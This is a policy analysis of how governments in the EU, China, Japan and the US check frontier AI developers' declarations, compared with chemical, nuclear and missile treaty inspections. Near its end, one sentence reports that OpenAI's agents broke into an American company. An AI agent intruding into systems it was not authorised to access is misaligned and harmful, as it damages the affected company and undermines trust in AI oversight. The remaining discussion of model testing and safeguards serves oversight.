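Nearly all known government tests of frontier models have so far relied on voluntary access. UK AISI and CAISI have carried out dozens, often before release, and developers have fixed faults that the British testers found. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which has had its powers only since August 2026, while the two institutes have been at work since 2023. Still, developers gave the institutes early access because they expected useful advice in return, whereas a company that expects a fine may answer only what the regulator asks.

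Regulators have mainly used their legal powers on companies that weren't cooperating. According to Mondaq, the 30 or so firms that received the letters about training data had stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks, and only a legal demand got their attention. CAISI and UK AISI can do little if a developer declines to cooperate, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to decline.

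The European rules also cover more risks than the voluntary American framework. In addition to hacking, developers of the most advanced models must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office is trying to keep some of the advantages of voluntary access. Its guidelines encourage developers to talk to its staff informally during training, and it can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal demand. Developers know that the office can order full access if these talks fail, which should make the talks more productive. But if the office never carries out an evaluation, developers will learn that they can refuse without consequences, and its position will be little better than that of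 a civil institute with fewer testers.

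## Several ministries under a central coordinator

The European Commission can order a developer to open its model to testers, but other bodies hold most of the evidence needed to check a declaration, including sales records, meter readings and intelligence about foreign hackers. One view is therefore that a body near the head of government should assign each check to whichever ministry has the evidence, collect the answers and settle disputes, rather than leaving the work to a single agency. China has the most developed version of this arrangement, Japan has a small one, and the United States began experimenting with it in October 2026.

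### What a coordinator adds

Suppose an American developer declares the 100,000-chip training run from the earlier example and says the finished model is poor at hacking. To check both statements, the government would want chip sales records from BIS, electricity data from the Energy Department, test results from CAISI and the NSA's knowledge of real attacks. The Treasury and CISA would want the conclusions so they could warn banks and patch government networks. If n agencies share information pair by pair, they need

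n(n − 1) / 2

separate arrangements, or 15 for these six. If each deals only with a coordinator, six are enough.

A shared database could save the same effort, so the stronger reason for having a coordinator is to settle disagreements between agencies. If the meter readings suggest a much longer run than the developer declared, but CAISI finds nothing unusual in the model, somebody has to decide whether to accept the declaration, and the developer needs to know whose decision is final. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, it was far from clear who had the final say.

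### China's joint rules

Chinese ministries issue many of their AI rules jointly, usually led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) lists the bodies that issued three of the main rules.

| Body | Recommendation algorithms (in force 2022) | Synthetic media (2023) | Generative AI (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
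| Cyberspace Administration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Public Security (police) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market regulator | Yes | No | No |
| National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning) | No | No | Yes |
| Ministries of education and of science; broadcasting regulator | No | No | Yes |

A ministry whose name is on a rule has agreed to the text, but it doesn't necessarily help with the checking afterwards. For generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration does most of the checking.

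### What the Cyberspace Administration checks

Under the generative AI measures, companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the training data must also be lawful and of good quality, and the model's output must fit "core socialist values".

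The company does much of the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It files the results with the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which tests the model before the national office decides. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, identifies GB/T 45654-2025 as the standard that companies must meet. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document that required acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more questions.

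The formula used earlier for o1 gives a standard error of about one percentage point at that pass mark, compared with eight in CAISI's hacking test. But the questions cover topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass easily and still be excellent at breaking into computer networks. The company also compiles the question bank itself. The administration had listed about 300 registered services by the end of 2024, so it has looked at far more products than UK AISI or CAISI, though probably in much less depth.

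According to Chinese lawyers who prepare these filings, the form also includes a question about the computing resources the company used for training. If they are right, the administration receives a rough compute declaration. However, the measures set no FLOP threshold, and there is no public evidence that officials compare the answer with chip purchases or electricity use.

Companies also don't have to file models they keep for internal research and use, because the measures cover only services offered to the public, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore keep its most capable model for its own researchers without registering it, much as a developer might in Europe. The government's AI safety framework has listed agents as a risk since September 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found no binding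 rules for them yet. The amended Cybersecurity Law calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but the passage quoted in *Boiling the Frog* assigns this to "the state" rather than to a particular ministry.

### Compute, the security services and the army

The planning commission and the industry ministry almost certainly know more about compute than the Cyberspace Administration does. The commission has steered new data centres towards eight regional hubs since 2022, and the ministry licenses commercial data centre operators. In August 2025 the ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 788 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, that is equivalent to 788,000 H100s, or nearly eight of the clusters in the example.

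The ministry presumably collects figures from individual sites to produce such a total. It could use these figures to check whether a developer had access to the compute it declared, but no public document describes the ministry doing so or passing the figures to the Cyberspace Administration. The total may also omit smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason not to report them.

Of the two main security ministries, only the Ministry of Public Security has a documented role in the AI rules. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, issued none of the three. It may still see some of the results. Since 2021, companies have had to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and foreign researchers have argued that these reports reach the Ministry of State Security. Model filings could reach it the same way, but nobody has shown that they do.

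The army answers to the Central Military Commission rather than the cabinet, and the Data Security Law leaves the rules on military data to that commission. Civilian officials probably don't check the army's models, and it is not publicly known who does.

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, has the best claim of any party body to coordinate the civilian ministries. The Cyberspace Administration also serves as the commission's office, under another name. The commission's role in particular AI disputes is not public. It can presumably overrule a ministry, but the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, could claim authority over the same dispute.

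This double role gives other ministries reason to take the Cyberspace Administration's requests seriously, but it also creates a conflict of interest. If the industry ministry thought the administration was treating a developer too harshly, the administration's own staff might prepare the papers for the meeting that decided the matter. A foreign government that received a Chinese declaration, perhaps through the AI dialogue announced in September 2026, would find it hard to tell which ministry had checked the figures.

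### Japan's small secretariat

Japan separates the coordinator from the technical office. Under a 2025 law, the prime minister chairs an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 with a few dozen staff, does the technical work. About ten ministries and agencies take part in the institute, including the police, the defence ministry and the national security secretariat. The institute has published guides to model evaluation and red-teaming that all of them can use.

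This arrangement makes sense for a country with few frontier developers. One small team learns how to test models, so the police and the defence ministry don't each have to hire their own. The institute's secretariat is in a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which handles both export control and energy policy. One Japanese ministry can therefore obtain much of the evidence about compute that the United States splits between BIS and the Energy Department.

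However, neither the institute nor the headquarters can force a developer to cooperate. The 2025 law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. Companies are expected to help, but the law contains no fines. If a developer gave the institute a false account of its model, the government could punish it only under another law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The American coordinator, the Super Intelligence Force, is new and, for now, temporary. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and named it using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. In the post reproduced in ETV Bharat's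 *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump wrote that the group would report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The four leaders come from different sides of the administration's argument over AI. Clayton joined after intelligence agencies had asked for a larger role in assessing models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ δημιουργεί τη «Super Intelligence Force»*, which partly relays the Washington Post. Michael has repeatedly opposed more regulation, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, places Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who have encouraged some oversight. A coordinator needs to hear every side, but these leaders may have to resolve their own disagreements before they can settle disputes between agencies.

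The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period, so the group's report is due about 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would give 1 February. Wiles can extend the group's life or hand its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on Politico's copy of the charter.

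Three committees divide the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists reporting and response under Michael, critical infrastructure under Kupor, and law enforcement and responsibility under Ferguson. Michael's tasks include creating ways for developers to warn the government quickly about break-ins and tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. The charter also reportedly covers whether the law should require such warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under such a requirement, developers would declare only incidents. None of the committees' announced tasks includes checking compute.

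It isn't clear whether Commerce and Energy, the departments with most of the compute data, take part. Press accounts of the charter name the NSA, the health department, Bessent and the defense secretary among the members, but not Commerce or Energy. Those lists are partial, so the two departments may still be members. If they aren't, the coordinator will have to ask Commerce for BIS's export reports and Energy for help from its laboratories.

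Leaving out Commerce would be especially odd because, according to Curi's sources, the department manages the voluntary model reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Executive Order 14409, however, gives the NSA director the final determination. Both could be true if CAISI runs the tests and the NSA judges the results, but the administration has not confirmed that division. Senator Mark Warner complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew whether Clayton's new role would include reviewing the most advanced models.

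### The White House accord and who checks it

On 29 September, five days before the announcement, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are to assess their models' risks, monitor the models' abilities and behaviour internally, and let outsiders review them, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

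The external auditors the signatories have agreed to hire will be the first to check whether a company is keeping its promises. At the time of Trump's announcement, the government had assigned no one to check the companies or the auditors. The meeting on 15 October partly changed this by creating a working group on the accord's implementation under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Clayton said the task force had set out a way to make sure companies carried out their commitments, but the published summary of his remarks does not explain how it would recognise a breach. He said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

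Kupor and other officials told Axios that audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional oversight. They are partly right. If an auditor tells a board that a model can help build a weapon, and the company tells investors the opposite, it risks lawsuits and prosecution. The FTC can also pursue a company that deceives its customers about safety. But securities law protects investors, and a false declaration could endanger the public without misleading them. Both kinds of case also require proof that the company's statement was false, and lawyers would need testers such as CAISI's to establish that.

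Ferguson's two jobs may make developers less frank. His agency is investigating the safety of systems from Anthropic and OpenAI while he helps lead a group that wants early warnings from the same companies. A developer's lawyers will want to know whether a warning sent to Michael's committee could end up in an FTC file. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by limiting punishment for people who promptly report their own mistakes, and the task force could propose the same for developers.

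### Staff, politics and authority

One objection to a central coordinator is that it has no technical staff of its own. Clayton, a lawyer and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry. If CAISI and the NSA disagreed about whether a hacking score was alarming, he would have trouble telling which was right and might side with the agency he knows better.

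Supporters can answer that judges settle technical disputes without being engineers, and that a coordinator can borrow experts. This is convincing if the coordinator only decides and acts, the last two steps in the earlier table, and leaves testing and interpretation to the agencies. The coordinator would still need a few people who can read an evaluation critically. Japan's institute shows that a small shared team can give many ministries technical advice, but it has not had to settle a public dispute between two powerful agencies over an unreleased model.

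Political control of the findings is harder to guard against. The task force has commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science and technology advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs those advisers, will lead the study. He has argued publicly against slowing AI development. Officials also expected the group to treat industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Because the study isn't finished, that expectation, together with reports that CAISI officials already answer informally to the White House, gives critics good reason to worry about political control.

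Defenders of a central coordinator reply that elected leaders should decide how much risk to accept, and that agencies have their own interests, such as Commerce's interest in chip sales. This justifies political control over the decision but not over the test result. A government can keep the decision and the result separate by having the testing agency record its finding before the coordinator sees it and send a copy to a legislative committee. In China, political requirements are part of the test itself, which checks whether a model adheres to the party's values.

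The American group also may not last. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Kupor told Curi that one possible outcome is dividing AI regulation among several agencies, in which case the disputes would continue after the group meant to settle them had closed.

The Justice Department has a lighter form of coordination, an internal task force that the attorney general created on 13 October to sort out overlapping AI cases and deal with Clayton's group. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that, when asked, prosecutors should notify the task force at the start of an investigation and again before they file charges or resolve a case. They can skip this in an emergency, and notification is not supposed to slow cases down.

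Agencies that check declarations could likewise tell the coordinator when they begin and again before they accept or reject a developer's statement. The coordinator could then notice that BIS had sales records contradicting what the developer told CAISI, without moving any staff or taking over any tests. But Clayton can't give orders to the commerce secretary the way the attorney general can to federal prosecutors. Even many of the intelligence agencies he coordinates belong to other departments, as the NSA does to the Pentagon. He would have to go to the president for a binding decision between departments.

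## How arms control treaties divided inspection work within governments

Arms control treaties deal with the division of work among a government's agencies by having each member state name a single national authority for declarations and inspections. On one view, AI needs the same arrangement, so that a developer would know where to file and a foreign government would know whom to ask, while ministries could keep their own evidence and experts. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because most of the sites its inspectors visit today belong to private companies. Nuclear and missile treaties divided the work differently, and the United States created two arms control agencies that it later merged into larger departments.

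### From a chemical plant to The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons and also covers civilian industry, because many of the weapons' ingredients have ordinary uses. Each state must make annual declarations about the relevant chemicals and plants, according to *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.

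Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an American company that makes 5,000 tonnes of acetone a year has to declare its production. Acetone isn't on the treaty's lists of dangerous chemicals, but a plant that makes it might be able to make something worse. The company files its declaration with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that surveyed AI developers in 2024. BIS describes the process in *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, which it submitted to the White House budget office. The form takes the company about five hours. BIS staff check it for gaps and errors, combine the figures with those of other companies and pass them to the State Department. As the national authority, the State Department sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Pentagon compiles declarations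 for its own sites and also sends them through the State Department.

The entries in the BIS document add up to 654 declarations, reports and notices in a year, which three full-time employees process for about $424,000. BIS estimates that it makes about 50 requests a year to companies for further information, but it has no electronic system for tracking them.

The United States took more than two and a half years to issue regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress passed the necessary law only in October 1998. The law (*22 USC 6711*) required the president to designate the State Department as the national authority and have it work with Commerce, Defense, Energy and the attorney general. A "turf battle" between State and Commerce then delayed the designation for another six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation*.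 President Clinton settled the dispute in June 1999 with an executive order (White House 1999). By then the country had been violating the treaty for over two years, because no authority existed to prepare the industry declaration. Commerce issued the regulations on 30 December 1999.

Because the law had already named State, the two departments were presumably arguing over who would control dealings with industry. A law that creates an AI authority would have to assign the tasks as well as the title, or Commerce and the NSA could have the same argument.

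### What happens during an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which plants to visit. The *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes what happens next in the United States. The State Department notifies the company in writing, and BIS asks whether the company consents to the inspection. If the company refuses, BIS seeks a warrant. BIS also leads the government team that accompanies the inspectors and can send staff early to help the company prepare.

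At the acetone plant, the inspectors would first get a briefing of up to three hours. They would then have 24 hours to tour the site and compare the declaration with production logs, inventories and shipping records. Inspections of plants that handle more dangerous chemicals can last up to 96 hours. The inspectors also look for undeclared chemicals of the most dangerous kind, so the visit tests whether the declaration is complete for that site as well as correct. The inspectors give no pass or fail grade, but before they leave, the two team leaders sign the preliminary findings. The OPCW later sends its final report to State, and BIS gives the company a copy.

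BIS does not host inspections at Pentagon or Energy Department sites. At military sites, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency escorts the inspectors. For many years, most of this work was at the depots where the Army was destroying its old chemical weapons, a job it finished in July 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted 21 inspections of American companies in a year. Each inspection cost the government an average of $24,731 and the company an average of $11,928. Undated BIS training slides give a worldwide target of 200 inspections for the year, so American companies probably receive about a tenth of the total.

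In this system, BIS is closer to a company's escort than to an independent checker. According to the handbook, it aims to limit disruption and protect business secrets while demonstrating compliance. The leader of the American team decides whether an inspector's request for access is reasonable. The OPCW does the independent checking. AI has no international inspectorate to receive and check declarations, so an American AI authority copied from this model would have to check them itself or get CAISI or the NSA to do it.

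### Britain's single office

In Britain, one office in the energy ministry both collects information from organisations and deals with the OPCW. The office used to belong to the trade and industry ministry and moved through government reorganisations. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says the office gathers information from about 350 organisations a year. It also licenses the few allowed to make or use the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents for medical research.

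Britain received five OPCW inspections in 2025, none of which left unresolved issues. Three were at plants in the same category as the acetone maker, and one of these included laboratory analysis of samples. The other two were at Porton Down, the defence ministry's laboratory, where inspectors visited a small facility for the most dangerous chemicals and a store of old weapons awaiting destruction.

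The British office also publishes more than BIS does. Its report to Parliament has tables going back to 1997, which show, for example, that the number of organisations in the acetone maker's category fell from 132 to 66. BIS reports inspection costs to Congress but has no plans to publish the declaration data it collects.

Britain met all its deadlines for 2025, and its single office has no second department to argue with over the industry declaration. But the United States has also run its system for a quarter of a century since settling the 1999 dispute, so dividing the work seems workable once everyone accepts the arrangement, and Britain's advantage was mainly at the start.

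### Where the chemical system is weak

An authority may do very little if its country hasn't adopted the national measures the convention requires. Without such laws, it can ask companies for figures but can't punish those that refuse. In a 2006 publication for industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that fewer than 40% of member states had adopted the required measures.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go only to declared sites. For other sites, a member state can request a challenge inspection, which can include a company whether or not it has to declare anything, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that the other state would request one in return.

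An incomplete declaration can remain in dispute for years, as Syria's did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and declared a stockpile that other countries then helped to destroy. OPCW specialists kept finding gaps in the declaration. According to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, 19 issues were still unresolved at the end of 2024, some of them serious. Syria had a national authority throughout to receive the OPCW's questions, but the government had reasons not to answer them.

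### Nuclear accounts and the search for what is missing

Nuclear safeguards make the state responsible for more of the accounting. Under the standard agreement that most countries have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the state must run its own system for tracking nuclear material. Plant operators measure what they hold and report to a national office, which reports to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then take their own measurements instead of relying on the state's.

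Both use the same sum:

M = B + A − R − E

B is the stock at the beginning of the period, A is what arrived or was produced, R is what left, and E is the stock at the end. M is the material unaccounted for. With no theft and perfect measurements it would be zero, but measurements are never exact. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If its measurements are uncertain by 1%, M could be off by 80 kilograms even if nothing had been stolen, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and surprise visits.

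The inspection of North Korea's 1992 declaration is the best example of an independent check that worked. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors took samples at the site, and the chemistry suggested that North Korea had done it several times. American satellite photographs then pointed to two undeclared waste stores. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had caught the false declaration using their own evidence and American intelligence, but they couldn't make North Korea correct it.

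That case and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and certain research. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice and sample dust and surfaces. About 140 states have a protocol in force. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021, and the IAEA has since been much less able to judge whether Iran's declarations are complete.

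The IAEA makes roughly 3,000 inspections and other visits a year with fewer than 300 inspectors. They report what they find, the agency's board decides whether a state has broken its agreement, and the UN Security Council can impose penalties. Governments divide their own part of the work differently. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects data from the plants it licenses and the Energy Department from its own sites, while BIS collects the extra declarations under the protocol from other companies. In the European Union, the Commission has its own nuclear inspectors, who check operators' accounts alongside the IAEA. The Commission therefore has decades of experience with work much like what the AI Office has just begun.

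### The On-Site Inspection Agency

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For the first time, each side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. No American agency had done such work before, and the government had less than six months to prepare before the treaty took effect in June 1988.

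In January 1988 President Reagan had the Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. Roland Lajoie, an Army general who spoke Russian, ran it. His deputies came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the State Department and the FBI, which all had a stake in the result. The FBI worried that Soviet inspectors would spy during their visits to the United States. The agency started with a few dozen people and grew to several hundred.

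That summer, its teams visited more than 100 Soviet sites in 60 days to check the number of missiles declared at each. Other teams watched the missiles being blown up, crushed or burnt. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years, up to 30 Americans at a time also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they checked large vehicles leaving the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

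The agency only collected facts. If an inspector found something odd, intelligence analysts and policy officials in several departments decided whether it was a violation, and diplomats raised it with Moscow. The general who ran the agency had deputies from the departments that would later judge his reports, which made it harder for him to slant them. Executive Order 14409 has a weaker safeguard, because the NSA director has to consult other officials but does not have their staff in his leadership.

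In October 1998 the Pentagon merged the agency with three other organisations to form the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. One studied the effects of nuclear weapons, one reviewed exports of military technology, and one helped former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. Supporters expected savings on headquarters staff and thought inspectors would benefit from working with weapons experts. But inspection became one job among many in an organisation of about 2,000 people, whose leaders might care more about the other jobs.

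Inspections continued after the merger. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent teams to Russian nuclear bases up to 18 times a year until the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. They didn't resume because Russia refused them, not because of how the US had organised its agencies. A merger seems to do little harm to inspectors when a treaty sets how many visits they may make, but CAISI has no such protection.

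### The end of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 as a separate body whose director could advise the president directly. The agency helped negotiate treaties, paid for research on verification and assessed whether other countries were keeping their promises. It had about 250 staff when it closed.

Supporters of a separate agency argued that the State Department needs good relations with foreign governments and may be reluctant to accuse them of cheating, while the Pentagon may prefer new weapons to limits on them. In the mid-1960s, for example, many at State wanted a shared NATO nuclear force that West Germany would help run. The agency's director, William Foster, argued for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, even at some cost to the alliance. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the shared force was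 never created.

Although the agency had its own law and director, its strength still depended on the president's support. After the first agreement on strategic missiles in 1972, senators who thought the agreement too generous to Moscow wanted tighter control over the agency. President Nixon replaced many of its senior officials and cut its budget by about a third.

In the 1990s, Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He and others argued that it duplicated work at the State Department and that, after the Cold War, arms control belonged in ordinary diplomacy. Opponents replied that the president would lose a separate source of advice, and that the State Department would be tempted to soften findings about countries whose help it needed. President Clinton agreed to merge the agency into the State Department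 in April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms had been holding up. The merger took effect on 1 April 1999.

Part of the agency's work continued because it was written into law. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act still requires the president to report every year on whether the United States and other countries are complying with arms control agreements. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) is one of these reports, and it names countries that other officials might prefer not to offend. A duty to publish findings can evidently outlast the agency that first produced them. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments and could benefit from a similar duty.

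It is hard to say whether the merger softened those findings. The State Department had its own diplomatic interests in mind when it wrote the later reports, but the old agency also had to negotiate its text with other departments, which argued for years in the 1980s about the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Few new treaties were expected at the time of the merger, so either the merger or the lack of new treaties could have caused a later decline in expertise.

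### Counting chips and copying models

Much of this could work for chips, which are made in a few factories, have serial numbers and aren't lost through evaporation or residue in pipes. The calculation used for nuclear material would be easier to apply to them. If a country starts the year with 100,000 advanced chips, imports 40,000 and scraps 3,000, it should have 137,000 at the end. If inspectors count 135,500, then 1,500 are missing, twice the number of H100s that triggers the American rule on rented computing. A gap of about 1% might be a measurement error with plutonium, but with chips it means that someone has lost them, moved them or made a bookkeeping mistake.

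Models are different because they are files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the owner can copy it in

2 × 10^12 × 8 / 10^10 = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes, and still has the original. The nuclear sum depends on material being in one place at a time, so it is useless here. Nor could inspectors confirm that a developer had destroyed a dangerous model in the way that they confirmed the destruction of missiles. They could watch it delete one copy and would have no idea how many others there were.

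| | Plutonium | Listed chemicals | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to check a declaration | Weigh it and take samples | Compare production records and take samples | Count them and read serial numbers | Test what they can do |
| Can the owner copy it? | No | No, but a plant can make more | No | Yes, in minutes |
| Who usually holds it? | States and nuclear companies | Chemical companies | Technology and cloud companies | AI developers |
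| Is there a treaty duty to declare it? | For most states | Yes | No | No |

The chemical inspections suggest that private ownership is manageable, though some people see it as a further obstacle because the INF inspectors mostly visited military bases. Chemical companies accept visits from foreign inspectors under rules agreed in advance, with a warrant for those that refuse, and they can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. But an AI developer has more to lose from a leak than an acetone maker, because a stolen model is a finished product.

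Timing is a bigger problem. About a quarter of the American plant sites in the acetone maker's category use a form to report that nothing has changed since the previous year, so annual declarations suit that industry. But the 90-day training run in the earlier example could begin and end between two annual declarations, and the model might be on sale before anyone in The Hague, or at an equivalent body for AI, had read the declaration. An AI authority would need notice of each large run, as the European Commission already requires.

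Cost shouldn't prevent data centre inspections. If inspecting a data centre cost the government ten times as much as inspecting a chemical plant, visiting 40 sites a year would cost about $10 million, the same as CAISI's appropriation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could supply some of the staff. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. These checks cover all kinds of goods, so probably few of the officers have much experience with AI clusters.

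The lack of a treaty matters more than any of this. In 1997 the United States had to declare its chemical plants but lacked the authority to do so. With AI, several agencies would like the job, but no state owes another a declaration. A government could still name an authority under its own law to prepare for negotiations, which would at least avoid repeating the delay of the late 1990s. But a US agency couldn't verify a Chinese declaration, nor a Chinese agency a US one, and the United States has so far shown little interest in an inspectorate that could.

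### The US-China incident channel

In autumn 2026 the two countries took a much smaller step. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Five days later, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

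Bessent is still the main American voice on the subject. On 10 November he said he expected the countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help each side understand the other's tests, but it is much less than sharing the results. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing and that neither government had said who would staff the channel.

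Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement, and an unwritten promise is much harder to check than a written declaration.

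In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres. The American centre is in the State Department, while the Soviet Union put its own in the defence ministry. Staff are on duty day and night, and most of the messages they exchange are routine. For example, a 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the date, the launch area and the expected impact area. Under New START alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

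The AI channel lacks those routine messages. Where rules specify what to report and when, a missing message is a warning, and the people at each end know the system works before they need it in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company in July, and if they had broken into a Chinese one, Beijing might well have suspected the NSA.

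The two governments could begin with a short form that gives the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the model is still running and whom to call. The United States and Russia set a precedent in 2013, when they agreed to use their nuclear centres for messages about cyber incidents. A short form also wouldn't require either side to reveal how its models work. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". The form might not satisfy him, but an alert about an accident gives no foreign body any power over American companies.

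The Treasury may not run the channel, despite Bessent's prominence. It has links to banks and will host the clearinghouse for software flaws, but State already has a round-the-clock centre with staff trained for this kind of work. Whichever department runs the channel will need a direct line to CAISI and the NSA, since a duty officer can't tell from a message whether a model's behaviour is dangerous. The Chinese side would need an office with similar access and permission to answer calls. Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

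## Whether rivalry between agencies weakens or improves checking

Several American agencies have a claim to checking frontier models, and in 2026 they fought over the work. Critics of such overlap say it wastes the time of scarce testers and confuses developers. They also fear that the agency or company with the best access to the president will end up controlling the process. Defenders reply that every checker makes mistakes and a second one may catch them. Part of the disagreement arises because "rivalry" can mean either two agencies testing the same model or two agencies fighting over which one tests it.

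### Landau's argument for overlap

The American political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He begins with an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot used other parts of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Engineers build in spares because they assume that any part can fail, but administrative reformers usually removed duplication as waste. Landau argued that if a government has only one office for a task, the task fails whenever that office fails.

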